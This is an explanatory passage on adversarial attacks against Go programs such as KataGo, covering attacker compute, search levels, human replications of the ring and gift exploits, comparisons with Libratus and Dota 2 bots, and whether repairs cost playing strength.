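Jumps like these make a flat training curve hard to interpret. The atari attacker improved fairly steadily against v9 and then stalled, and it can't win at 8,192 visits. The stall could be a permanent plateau or a pause before a jump. Tseng and colleagues could not predict how much more compute the attacker would need to win even 10% of its games at 65,536 visits. But a9 wins 42% at that setting, so v9 has a weakness there.

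It is also hard to predict which attacks will keep working when the victim searches more. The continuous attacker, the big attacker and a9 kept winning against victims that searched far more than those they had mostly trained against, but the gift, atari and stall attackers did not. One explanation is that the first three had more training. Including the training of the ancestors each attacker started from, the first three used between 3,671 and 7,337 V100 GPU-days, and the other three used between 1,401 and 2,434. Excluding the ancestors' training, however, the big attacker used only 293 GPU-days and the gift attacker used about 1,700.

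Another explanation is the attacker's starting point. The gift and atari attackers began from an early attacker that could beat KataGo only without search, whereas the three successful attackers descended from ones that already won at high settings. The stall attacker doesn't fit this explanation, because it started from the original cyclic attacker and still collapses. Nobody can yet tell which starting point will lead to a strong attack, so a developer needs to try several before relying on a failed re-attack.

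### Tuning the attacker to the defence

Training an attacker also involves many smaller choices, and settings that work well against one victim may work badly against another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) measured this on tasks that require little enough compute to train hundreds of attackers. The victims control simulated robots that have to run or hop. The attacker slightly alters what the victim observes at each step, rather than acting as a second player.

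The researchers trained six agents, each with a different defence, and attacked each one with the same 432 configurations of a single attack method. They listed the strongest 5% of configurations (about 22) against each defence and compared the lists in pairs. The pairs had low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A developer who tunes an attacker against the old agent and reuses the settings on the corrected one is therefore likely to miss the strongest attacks, and the correction will look better than it is.

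The choice of attack method can matter just as much. The full evaluation used three methods and 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 that Andam and colleagues describe as typical. On one walking task, an agent scored 5,781 without an attack. The most damaging of 600 attackers from one method lowered the score to 4,701, which would suggest the agent is robust, but the most damaging attacker from another method lowered it to 1,624.

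Averages over attackers can hide this kind of failure. In one comparison of five agents, one agent ranked first by both mean and median even though some attackers had reduced its score to almost nothing. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score, or the average over only the most damaging attackers, such as the worst 5%. In Go, the average win rate of a9, the atari attacker and the stall attacker against v9 at 4,096 visits is 23%, but anyone who can run a9 will win 59% of the time.

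Trying fewer configurations saves compute but can miss the strongest attack. When the researchers tried random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations, they never found a stronger attack than they had with the full grid, though they came closer with larger samples.

These tasks differ greatly from Go, where an attacker can't tamper with what its opponent sees. The researchers also chose each defence's settings by its results against the same attackers, so the scores probably overstate how well all six work. Neither point gives much reason to think that tuning matters less in Go, but checking would take far more compute. The stall attacker, which used the least compute of the re-attacks by Tseng and colleagues, took 211 V100 GPU-days. Repeating it with 432 configurations would take about 91,000, more than twice their estimate for training the May 2024 KataGo. Developers could run many short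 trials and continue only the promising ones, but this might have eliminated the original cyclic attacker during its first few hundred GPU-days.

### Counting the cost of an attack

A fix can be useful without stopping every attack if it makes attacks much more expensive. Whether it has done so depends on what the researchers count. Most of the Go attackers started from older attackers, so each has two costs, one that includes its ancestors and one for its new training alone. These are the costs in V100 GPU-days, from the estimates of Tseng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues:

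| Attacker | With ancestors | New training | Victim's training | Share with ancestors | Share for new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained attacker of 2023 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 25,888 | 13% | 4.5% |
| Continuous | 4,476 | 1,098 | 33,482 | 13% | 3.3% |
| Gift | 1,865 | about 1,700 | 33,482 | 6% | 5.1% |
| Big | 3,671 | 293 | 41,511 | 9% | 0.7% |
| a9 | 7,337 | 1,005 | 28,296 | 26% | 3.6% |
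| Atari | 1,401 | 1,237 | 28,296 | 5% | 4.4% |
| Stall | 2,434 | 211 | 28,296 | 9% | 0.7% |
| Vision transformer attacker | 2,632 | 409 | 563 | 467% | 73% |

Training the big attacker took 9% as much compute as training its victim if the attacker's ancestors are counted, and 0.7% if they are not. The lower figure is right for someone who already has the 2023 attacker and wants to estimate the compute needed to break the next version of KataGo. Someone starting with nothing would need up to 3,671 GPU-days, or fewer if there is a shorter route. Counting ancestors also changes which attack appears to need less compute. The gift attacker took less than half as much compute as the continuous attacker with ancestors included, but about 50% more when only new training is counted.

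The attack on the vision transformer took less compute than the program's own training if only the attack's new training is counted, but more than four times as much if the earlier versions it was built from are included. Both ratios are high mainly because the team trained this program for only 563 GPU-days, about a fortieth of what the June 2022 KataGo took.

The ratio of attacker to victim compute also depends on how much of the victim's training is counted. The atari attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, or 5% of the 28,296 that went into v9. That share is small mainly because most of v9's compute went into teaching KataGo to play Go before any repair began. The nine-round repair took about 6,615 GPU-days: 282 for training the victims, about 4,110 for attackers a1 to a8, and 2,223 for the original cyclic attacker. The atari attacker used 21% as much compute as the whole repair and about five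 times as much as training the victims during the repair.

One could quote the 5% to argue that attackers have the advantage, or the factor of five to argue that defenders do. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, but also that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it. These conclusions are compatible because they use different denominators. The 5% is relevant to whether a program is safe from people with far less compute than its developer. The 21% is the fairest of the three figures for judging the repair, because a developer must find attacks before training against them.

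The ratio of attack compute to defence compute looks similar for the official correction to KataGo. KataGo's estimated training compute rose by about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network before the correction and the May 2024 network. Only a few tenths of a percent of its games started from positions added to counter the attacks. If that share had been 0.3% throughout, those games would have used about 55 GPU-days, and the big attacker's 293 GPU-days would again be about five times the compute used for the defence.

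An attacker's training compute also means little without the win rate it produced and the victim's search level. After 500 GPU-days, the atari attacker won over 60% of its games against v9 at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the uncorrected KataGo. By this measure, KataGo took less compute to attack after nine rounds of repair. But at 4,096 visits the atari attacker never won more than a few percent of its games, while the original attacker won 97% against the uncorrected KataGo after 2,223 GPU-days.

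Wang and colleagues saw signs that the official correction had made KataGo harder to exploit. Each point of win rate against the May 2023 network took more compute than against uncorrected networks, and they thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much compute to be practical. The big attacker's result a year later doesn't fit this trend well. It reached a 75% win rate against a network with 4.7 times as much of this training, using a quarter as much new compute, though it started from the attacker that had already beaten the May 2023 network.

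Small differences between these percentages mean little because the compute figures are estimates. Tseng and colleagues estimated KataGo's training compute by taking the compute per row of training data from an earlier run on known hardware, then multiplying it by 1.25 or 1.75 for later periods in which KataGo searched more during training. This gives 21,681 GPU-days for the June 2022 network, so training the original attacker took 10% as much compute as training its victim. Wang and colleagues had put the same attacker at 14% because their estimate for KataGo was lower. For the May 2024 network, the formula gives about 38,300 GPU-days rather than the published 41,511, which would raise the big attacker's share from 8.8% to 9.6%.

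Some reported compute figures for attacks are also idealized. Training a1 took 703 GPU-days, but the team reports 238 because an inefficient configuration slowed the run.

### What more search does for the victim

The next table shows attackers' win rates at different levels of victim search. Each attacker faces the victim it trained to beat. A dash means that neither study reports a figure for that setting.

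| Attacker | Victim | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | KataGo, June 2022 | – | 97% | – | 72% at 10 million |
| Retrained attacker of 2023 | KataGo, May 2023 | – | 47% | – | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | – | 65% | 27% | |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | – | 75% | 56% | |
| a9 | v9 | – | 59% | 42% | |
| Vision transformer attacker | Vision transformer | – | – | 78% | |
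| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | – | – | Drops sharply above 1,024 |
| Atari | v9 | 81% | 4% | – | No wins at 8,192 |
| Stall | v9 | 91% | 5% | – | |

The first six attackers still win a substantial share of games at very high search levels, but the win rates of the last three fall sharply. In a test at 512 visits, the atari and stall attackers would have ranked among the most dangerous, while at 4,096 visits they would have ranked as nearly harmless. Both results are correct, so a claim that a fix works has to include the search level.

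The introduction to the paper by Tseng and colleagues reports two win rates without visit counts: retraining the original attacker raised its win rate against KataGo's corrected network from 0% to 92%, and a9 beats v9 90% of the time. In the paper's table of results, no ring attacker wins more than 75% against a corrected KataGo, and a9 wins 59% or 42%, depending on the search level. The higher figures presumably come from victims with less search. The table's figures are the ones to use because the table lists the test conditions.

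More search makes a program stronger against almost any opponent, so an attacker's win rate can fall even if search isn't correcting the mistake. The baseline is a copy of the victim with a fixed search budget. For all the defended victims, the strongest attackers' win rates stayed above the copy's as the victim's search increased, so the victim needed more search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy.

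Rough numbers show how large the difference is. On the Elo scale, a win rate p corresponds to a rating advantage of

400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

As v9's search increases from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, a9's advantage over it falls by about 119 points, or 30 per doubling. By the same calculation, the big attacker loses 37 points per doubling and the continuous attacker loses 70. Between 512 and 4,096 visits, the atari attacker loses about 270 points per doubling and the stall attacker loses about 300.

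For comparison, Tseng and colleagues' estimates imply that the June 2022 KataGo gains about 200 points per doubling between 1 and 4,096 visits. The gain tends to shrink at higher visit counts, and the vision transformer gained 111 points when visits doubled from 32,768 to 65,536. So extra search helps much less against the persistent ring attackers than against ordinary opponents, but it helps at least as much against the atari and stall attackers. The comparison is crude because it mixes programs and search ranges, but the gaps are large.

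The difference may depend partly on how far ahead the victim has to look. The punishment for a gift comes within a small, fixed number of moves, so a somewhat longer search can find it. But the move that makes a ring's capture unavoidable can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

KataGo's strength also depends on how many search threads it uses. Running several threads at once saves time but makes each visit slightly less useful. KataGo's own benchmarks suggest that each extra thread reduces its rating by about 2 points at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues therefore lowered their rating estimate for the vision transformer from 3,974 to 3,848 when it ran with 64 threads. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 threads in their test at 10 million visits, so KataGo was probably weaker there than the visit count suggests.

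### The attacker's own search

The attackers in these tests used 600 visits per move, so against a victim using 512 they might have been winning only because they searched more. Tseng and colleagues checked this with the three attackers that collapse at higher settings, keeping the victim at 512 visits and reducing the attacker's search. With 64 visits, the attackers still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and the stall attacker did as well as it had with 600. With no search, they won between 13% and 29%. A weak Go player with no search should lose every game against a superhuman program, so searching more doesn't fully explain these attackers' wins.

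The attacker's 600 visits also take less compute than 600 visits by the victim would, because only about half of them run the victim's network. The rest run the attacker's own network, which has about 1 million parameters, compared with 26 million in the December 2023 KataGo. The attacker therefore runs the larger network about 300 times per move, while the victim runs it up to 512 times.

More search for the attacker doesn't always help. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits, and that more visits may have hurt.

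How the attacker models its victim can matter more. The passing attacker had trained only against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with 8 visits, it won 15% of its games when it predicted KataGo's replies from the policy output alone, and 88% when it ran KataGo's full search for each prediction. The attacker's network and the victim were the same in both tests. A developer who saw only the 15% result might have concluded that a little search was almost enough to stop the attack.

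### Smaller boards

Re-attacks would take much less compute on a small board, and KataGo can play on boards from 7×7 upwards. Tseng and colleagues tested each attacker at 512 victim visits on every size up to 19×19. The gift attacker's and a9's exploits worked only on boards of at least 11×11, and the atari attacker's only on boards of at least 15×15. A developer who tested a fix for any of these attacks on 9×9, a common size for beginners, would see no exploits even if the fix had done nothing.

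The attackers won games on 7×7 and 8×8 without using rings or gifts. KataGo always wins as Black when it plays itself on these boards, so White's extra points for moving second seem to have been too few. The game is also simple enough at these sizes for an attacker to learn to play competently against its victim's usual moves. Win rates alone could make these ordinary wins look like an exploit that works on 7×7, disappears at 9×9 and returns at 11×11.

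The lack of exploits on medium-sized boards is weak evidence too. More than half of the attackers' training games were on 19×19 and only 2.9% were on 9×9, so more training on small boards might have produced exploits. Tseng and colleagues still expect defence to be easier on smaller boards. David Wu considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, and a program that plays almost perfectly has few mistakes to exploit. Tseng and colleagues recommend boards of at least 13×13 for anyone who can't use 19×19.

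### Settings that differ between training and testing

An attacker can also train against a slightly different victim from the one it will face in the test. In normal play, KataGo chooses its move by a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that favours moves the search has explored thoroughly. This makes KataGo stronger, but its training software turns it off because Wu found that it slowed self-play learning. The attackers therefore trained against a weaker KataGo than the one in the tests. Other options also differed, including how much randomness KataGo uses in choosing its moves.

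The effect misled Tseng and colleagues partway through the attack on the vision transformer, when the attacker's win rate was about 14 points higher in training than in testing. They changed the training settings to match the test and moved the victim back from 1,024 visits to 256, because the attacker had advanced too early. They made a similar correction during a9's training, after noticing that its results were improving in training but not in tests.

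A mismatch like this can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. Quoting the training win rate overstates the attack's strength. An attacker that practised against the wrong version of the victim may fail in the test, and the tester may then wrongly attribute the failure to the fix.

A single option can also determine whether an exploit works. As Black, the stall attacker depends on KataGo's "conservative pass" option, which stops v9 from answering the attacker's opening passes with a winning pass. With the option off, an attacker that plays half its games with each colour can win at most 50% overall, compared with 91% in the published test, even though the network that misjudges the ring is the same. Unlike an overall win rate, separate rates for each colour would show that the option affects only the games played as Black.

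### What to report

For other people to interpret the result of a re-attack, successful or not, the developers should state:

- where each attacker started, how many training runs they tried and what happened to the ones that failed, including whether the win rate was still rising when they stopped;
- which training settings they tuned, over what range, and whether they did the tuning against the corrected agent or reused settings from an earlier one;
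- the compute for the new training alone and with all ancestors, next to the victim's total training cost and the cost of the fix;
- the attacker's win rate at several levels of victim search, with the number of threads, the attacker's own search and the baseline of the victim against its fixed copy;
- the board size, the rules, the results for each colour and every option that differs between training, testing and normal use;
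- the number of games and a confidence interval for each win rate.

The last item matters most at high search levels, where games are slow and samples are small. The 2023 attacker won 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000 visits, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 33%. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, with an interval of about 42% to 52%, so the drop between the two settings is real, though its size is uncertain. Against the uncorrected KataGo, the original attacker won 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits (about 69% to 91%) and 72% of 50 at 10 million (about 58% to 84%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

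## Human players repeating the exploit

A trained attacker can run its victim's network to predict the victim's replies, but a person has only the board and what they remember from games they have studied. The program will soon make a move that did not appear in those games, so an exploit that still works for a person can't depend on a memorized sequence of moves.

Readers of the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued about how much a human win with the cyclic attack proves. One objected that the human is only carrying out a strategy that a program found with a lot of compute. The essay's writer replied that nobody can memorize a whole tree of winning lines, so the person must have learned something more abstract that applies to many positions. Both are right, because a human win shows that the exploit is a general strategy but not that people would have found it themselves.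 Many enthusiasts and professionals practised with KataGo after it came out in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness in the years before their attacker did.

### The first replications

Kellin Pelrine, a very strong but non-professional Go player and a co-author of both main KataGo studies, learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacker's game records. Based on Pelrine's tournament record, the essay's writer estimates that he was a 6-dan amateur when he was active, roughly the level of an international master in chess.

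Pelrine's main target was JBXKata005, a customized KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server and whose operators had no connection with the research team. He played it under the server's normal conditions for humans, without help from a program, and won 14 of 15 games (a 95% interval of about 68% to nearly 100%). According to *Human games*, a page on the team's website, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

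Pelrine also won when the bot started with three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed before the first move. A human professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent practically every time. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. By move 141 he had closed a circle around the bot's ring, but the circle had so many defects that the bot could easily have saved itself or captured key stones. It did neither and lost the ring. The handicap games are better evidence than even games, because nobody could overcome a nine-stone deficit against this bot by playing ordinary Go well.

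Pelrine then beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each at 100,000 visits. David Wu had trained the KataGo network for a tournament, and the team expected it to be at least as strong as their usual target. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The team doesn't report how many attempts the wins at 100,000 visits took, so the results can't show how much the extra search helped.

The games on KGS show that a player with no special access can exploit the weakness against a bot with its normal settings. It is still unlikely to come up by accident. Wu commented on the essay that a notable large ring appears in top professional Go only every few years and usually makes the news.

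Wang and colleagues report that other players have independently reproduced the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed-source Chinese program. In a comment on the essay, the team adds that someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it nine stones. These reports make it very unlikely that the attack depends on something peculiar to Pelrine. But they don't include the number of games or failed attempts, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether any of the wins were against a corrected network.

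### Wins against corrected programs

For the question of whether a fix generalizes, the later games matter more. In 2024, Pelrine tried to copy three newer attacks against the December 2023 KataGo, which had by then trained on ring positions for a year. He also attacked the vision transformer, where the attempted fix was the different kind of network. Tseng and colleagues report these results:

| Program | Attack he copied | Program's visits | Result |
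|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1 | Won |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, no wins |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous (rings) | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Big (rings) | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Vision transformer | Rings | 65,536 | Won (number of attempts not reported) |

The continuous attack was the hardest to copy. Pelrine carefully reproduced its shapes, including the pair of cuts inside the ring, but kept losing because KataGo saved the ring in time. The page *Positional adversarial training* goes through the game he finally won. By move 232 the ring was almost closed. Pelrine then waited for KataGo to attack the inner group, and that attack completed the pair of cuts at move 266. At move 277, he disguised his last threat by filling one of the ring's liberties with a move that also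 threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail. KataGo would still have been well ahead if it had saved the ring at move 280 by capturing part of the inner group. It played elsewhere again, Pelrine filled another liberty, and the ring was lost.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the valuable tail made KataGo less likely to search the moves that threatened the ring. KataGo also chose the critical wrong move when they gave it 4,096 visits, so the same idea might work against more search. The trained attacker doesn't seem to use this kind of double threat. It may rely on blind spots too subtle for a person to notice, or its strategy may have a part that Pelrine missed. In either case, Pelrine found another way to stop the corrected KataGo from defending its ring, and training KataGo only on the attacker's games might not have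 covered it.

The big attack was much easier for Pelrine. The attacker he copied had trained against the May 2024 KataGo, but he used its strategy on the December 2023 network to compare the result with his earlier attempts. The game is therefore a small held-out test, because the December network had never trained on this attacker's positions. Pelrine needed an inner group that was large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or link the ring to its other stones. He also gave his surrounding groups many liberties so that KataGo could not save the ring by capturing one of them. KataGo's last chance came at move 232, when it could have forced a seki and gained time to capture a different group. It did not, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

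The idea of adding liberties came from an earlier finding about how the attack beats search. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that KataGo lost to the cyclic attacker when searching with 1,600 visits and 25 that it lost with 10 million. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the fastest possible capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.4 at 10 million, although the attacker in the 10-million-visit games had also trained for longer. To beat more search, the attacker apparently has to make the ring impossible to save further ahead of the capture. A person can do this deliberately by giving the surrounding groups more liberties.

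Pelrine found the vision transformer the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. In the game on *Vision transformer*, he had built a loose square group by move 56, modelled on the original attacker's wins against this program. He filled the ring's liberties from about move 176, and the program could not save the ring after move 208. The high visit count is less impressive than it looks beside the KataGo results, because the transformer is weaker than KataGo at the same amount of search and had no special training on rings.

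### Why people struggle with the gift attack

When KataGo searched with one visit per move, Pelrine could easily get it to give away two stones in a position where the superko rule would stop it from recapturing. He struggled to keep KataGo's lead small enough for the mistake to matter, and some attempts failed because he was still behind after capturing the stones.

In the game he won, he began preparing a place for a gift at move 70 and then pushed into KataGo's territory so that a gift would change the score more. He prepared a second place from move 154 and a third from move 186. KataGo offered two stones at move 177, but he didn't take them because KataGo was threatening to capture four of his. He tried to leave as few such threats as possible, since KataGo can use one to change the board and then recapture without repeating a position. KataGo's gifts at moves 193 and 215 decided the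 game. Each brought a dead group back to life, and KataGo resigned soon after the second.

At 256 and 512 visits he could still build the shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack depends on two conditions that conflict once KataGo searches. KataGo has to value the area enough to play there, but it must not search there long enough to see what happens next. If there are more valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead of the gift. If there are none, KataGo's search predicts that the opponent will play in the area too, so it examines the moves after the opponent accepts the gift and finds the bad outcome.

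The attacker has to balance the value of moves across the whole board, and the balance has to be more exact as the search grows. A trained attacker can consult KataGo's network, so it can probably do this far more precisely than a person, who has to guess. Ring attacks don't require this balance. They work better the less KataGo searches near the ring, and a person can focus on hiding the danger there.

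This explanation fits the failures, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to take positions from Pelrine's failed games, change the value of moves far from the gift, and see whether KataGo then offers the stones. The search tree would also show whether KataGo rejected the gift because its search found the danger or because it barely searched that move.

### One expert and a handful of games

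The trained gift attacker won 91% of its games against the same network at 512 visits, where Pelrine had failed. His attempts alone would have suggested that 512 visits were enough to stop the attack. A human failure may show only that the exploit is hard for people to carry out. It also doesn't make the program human-robust, since any amateur would keep the two stones.

The successes are more solid evidence. Pelrine is an author of the studies, so he had an interest in the outcome and knew the attacks unusually well. But the game records are public, and anyone can replay them and check that the corrected KataGo lost a ring it could have saved. One such game refutes the claim that the correction removed the weakness. Estimating how often people can win, or comparing the difficulty of two attacks, takes far more evidence.

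Consider the gap between more than 20 attempts for the continuous attack and three for the big one. Suppose both had the same chance p of success in every game. The probability of failing at least 20 times with one and succeeding within three games with the other is

(1 − p)^20 · [1 − (1 − p)^3]

This peaks at about 5%, when p is about 4.5%, so luck alone is not a very good explanation. But Pelrine's chances may have changed between the two wins. He won with the continuous attack on 19 May 2024 and with the big attack on 4 July, so he had already practised the first attack when he used the second. On the other hand, KataGo had eight times as many visits in the later game, which should have made it harder to beat. The big attack is probably easier for people, as Tseng and colleagues believe, but someone who learned the two in the opposite order might find a smaller difference.

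It is also hard to tell how much the correction helped against human players. The bots in the first replications presumably had little or no training on rings, and Pelrine beat one of them almost every time. Against the corrected KataGo, he needed more than 20 attempts with one version of the attack, but only three with another at a higher search setting. This suggests the training made some rings much harder to exploit and left others fairly easy. But he changed the program, the search and the attack between these tests, and there is no matching series of games against the uncorrected network.

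A fairer comparison would give several strong players the same material to study and a fixed number of games against both the old and the corrected network, in random order and with the same number of visits per move. The players would report every game. Tseng and colleagues describe no human attempts against v9, the result of their nine rounds of repair, or against the May 2024 KataGo, so nobody knows how those corrections would do against people.

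### Repairs during a poker match

In these Go games, the program stayed fixed while Pelrine looked for a way to beat it. With the poker program Libratus, the developers kept making repairs as the experts played. In 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days and 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, explain that it began with a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified game with only some of the possible bet sizes. Such a program may round a bet that the simplified game leaves out to one that it includes, which is the weakness Lisý and Bowling had exploited.

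During the match, a part of Libratus called the self-improver worked on these gaps overnight. It used the professionals' bets to decide which missing branches of the game to add, then calculated a strategy for them. The game is too large to add every branch in advance. Carnegie Mellon University, where Libratus was developed, contrasts this method with the more usual approach of learning an opponent's mistakes, which leaves a program open to exploitation if the opponent changes strategy.

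That difference matters for whether the repairs would generalize. When KataGo trains against one attacker, it may learn only how to disrupt that attacker's habits. Libratus used the professionals' bets to choose where to repair its strategy, but the repair approximated perfect play against anyone who made the same bet. It should therefore work against other players who bet the same amount. There is less reason to expect it to help against a bet size that nobody had tried.

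The match can't show whether the repairs to Libratus generalized. The professionals were learning while Libratus changed, and Libratus also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand. A trick that stopped working might have failed for any of these reasons. A proper test would attack frozen copies of the blueprint from before and after a repair in the same way, including with bet sizes the professionals had not used. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

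Another part of Libratus comes with a guarantee that covers every opponent. During a hand, it solves a more detailed version of the part of the game still to be played. Let σ be the original strategy, and let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that differs from σ only in the parts that Libratus solves again. If Libratus's estimates of what the opponent could win in those parts are off by at most Δ, Brown and Sandholm prove that the new strategy σ′ satisfies

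ε(σ′) ≤ ε(σ*) + 2Δ

where ε is exploitability. This is an upper bound, which no number of games against professionals could provide. But it gives no actual figure for Libratus, because the exact errors in its estimates are unknown, and ε(σ*) can still be large if the original strategy is weak in the parts that stay the same.

### Tricks in Dota 2

Experts can also miss a weakness because they are trying to play well. In 2017, OpenAI built a bot for one-on-one matches in Dota 2, a video game in which each side controls a hero and defends its towers. OpenAI's *Dota 2* reports that the bot went undefeated against many top professionals in the week before it beat another, Dendi, in a public match. Players still found ways to beat the bot, which OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* sorts into three types.

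In one exploit, the player repeatedly lured away the computer-controlled soldiers as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player around the map and the bot's tower eventually fell. In another, the player bought two cheap items to move faster than the bot at the start, got a quick first kill, and then needed only one more to win. The third required landing three to five attacks in quick succession at the very beginning, which OpenAI says took a lot of skill. The first two seem to have depended more on knowing the trick.

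OpenAI wrote that fixing these problems in the one-on-one game "would be similar to fixing the Pajkatt bug", a fault named after a professional player. OpenAI didn't say there that it had made such a fix, so the statement is no evidence about whether one would generalize. It added that the same tactics would not count as exploits in the full game, which has five players on each side. A separate fix for each tactic would presumably not be enough there.

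OpenAI later opened its five-player system, OpenAI Five, to the public for a week. PCGamesInsider.biz reports that it won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the event a test of whether the system was exploitable and said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. This is decent evidence that OpenAI Five had no weakness as simple as luring away the soldiers, because so many people were looking. But the event did not retest the one-on-one bot, since OpenAI Five was a different system playing a different version of the game. A week is also a short search, given that people used KataGo for about three years before a trained attacker revealed the ring exploit to them.

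## Whether the fix cost playing strength

A correction that stops an exploit can still be a bad trade if the program then plays worse against everyone else. Developers usually check this by playing the corrected program against its predecessor and converting the score into a difference in Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the Elo formula predicts that the higher-rated player's average score will be

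E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. Rearranged, this is the formula used earlier to turn attackers' win rates into rating advantages. Near 50%, each percentage point of score is worth about 7 rating points.

### The cost of the passing rule

The rule against early passing allows the cleanest comparison, because developers can switch it on or off without changing the network. Any difference in strength must come from the rule or from chance. Wang and colleagues played the patched KataGo against the original in two matches:

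| Visits per move | Wins for the patched program | Rating difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 456 of 1,000 | −31 | −53 to −9 |
| 2,048 | 461 of 1,000 | −27 | −49 to −5 |

The paper describes the patched program as "about as strong" as the original. Neither interval includes zero, so the patched program was probably a little weaker. Two equally strong programs would produce a result at least as lopsided as the first row's in about 0.6% of matches, and one at least as lopsided as the second row's in about 1.5%. The loss is small, though. KataGo gains roughly 200 points each time its search doubles, so about a tenth more search would make up 27 points. The description is therefore fair for someone who just wants a strong opponent. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the matches can't show whether the loss depends on the amount of search.

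Without search, the patched program won 44 fewer games in 1,000 than an equal program would have. The rule might weaken its play slightly in every game, or it might turn a few won games into losses. The standoffs in which the patched program has to play and lose its stones suggest the second explanation, but a match score alone can't distinguish the two.

### The cost of nine rounds of repair

Tseng and colleagues estimate that v9, the victim after nine rounds of attack and repair, is 107 points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. When the two played at that setting, the original won 66% of the games, which the formula converts to a 115-point gap. The two figures are close but not independent, because the team estimated v9's rating from games against the same original network. The victims from the other eight rounds were also slightly weaker than the original.

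A loss of 107 points is more than three times the loss from the passing rule, and v9 would need about 45% more search to make it up. Against a program as strong as the original, v9's expected score is 35%, compared with 50% for the original. The loss hardly matters against people. When Tseng and colleagues wrote, the highest human rating on record was 3,877, and they put v9 at 5,017. If the rating formula holds over such a large gap, both v9 and the original would score about 99.9% against the top-rated human.

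The team had tried to limit the loss of playing strength by taking about 90% of the training data from ordinary self-play. They chose that share after testing ten blends of stored games for 25 million training steps each. They also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to a tenth of KataGo's default, because further training at the default rate caused a large initial drop in strength.

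These trials could have missed some of the eventual loss in playing strength. The nine victims trained for 256 million steps in total, about ten times as long as each trial. The trials also used self-play games from KataGo's official training, whereas the victims later generated their own games using 300 visits per move (compared with 1,500 in the official program's full searches), only one set of scoring rules, and no handicap games. Some of the 107 points may therefore come from these simpler settings, not from training against attackers.

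A control run could show whether training on the attackers' games caused the loss in strength. The original network would be trained for the same number of steps with the same simplified settings, but only on self-play. If it also lost about 100 points, the attackers' games would not be the cause. Training all nine victims took 282 V100 GPU-days, so a control would take little compute compared with the attacks, but Tseng and colleagues do not report one.

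### Why the official networks can't isolate the cost

The official KataGo became stronger after David Wu added ring positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues estimate the ratings on the scale goratings.org uses for professional players. The original's rating at 4,096 visits is calculated from v9's rating and the gap between the two.

| Program | Visits per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
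| Original KataGo, June 2022 | 1 | 2,738 |
| Original KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 5,124 |
| v9 | 4,096 | 5,017 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 64 | 3,951 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 64 | 3,967 |
| Vision transformer | 32,768 | 3,863 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 3,974 |

The corrected networks were already superhuman at 64 visits, but the correction was only one of several changes. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on 49% more data than the June 2022 network. Its training games had used more search since March 2023, when full searches went from 1,500 visits to 2,000. The project had also introduced a new network design that plays better than the old ones for the same computation per move. The total change in strength is

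change = ordinary training + more search in training + new design + correction

A large gain is therefore compatible with a correction that cost 20 points, or one that cost nothing.

The December 2023 and May 2024 networks share a design, which removes one of these complications. Between the two, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attackers, and the estimated rating rose by 16 points. But the later network also had 10% more training data, so the rise doesn't show whether the new positions helped or hurt. They would have lowered the rating by 14 points if the extra data alone added 30, or raised it by 6 if the data added 10.

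KataGo's official fix probably reduced its playing strength only slightly. At most a few tenths of a percent of its training games started from positions added to counter the attacks, while about 14% already started from other unusual positions, chosen to improve its play in difficult situations and its analysis of human games. Nobody has published a direct measurement of the fix's effect on playing strength.

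To measure whether the correction weakened the agent's play, the developers could start two training runs from the last network before the correction. One run would include the ring positions, while the other would play the same number of games from ordinary starting positions. Everything else would stay the same, including the network design, the search and the amount of training. Several pairs of runs would be better than one, because two runs with identical settings can differ in strength by chance.

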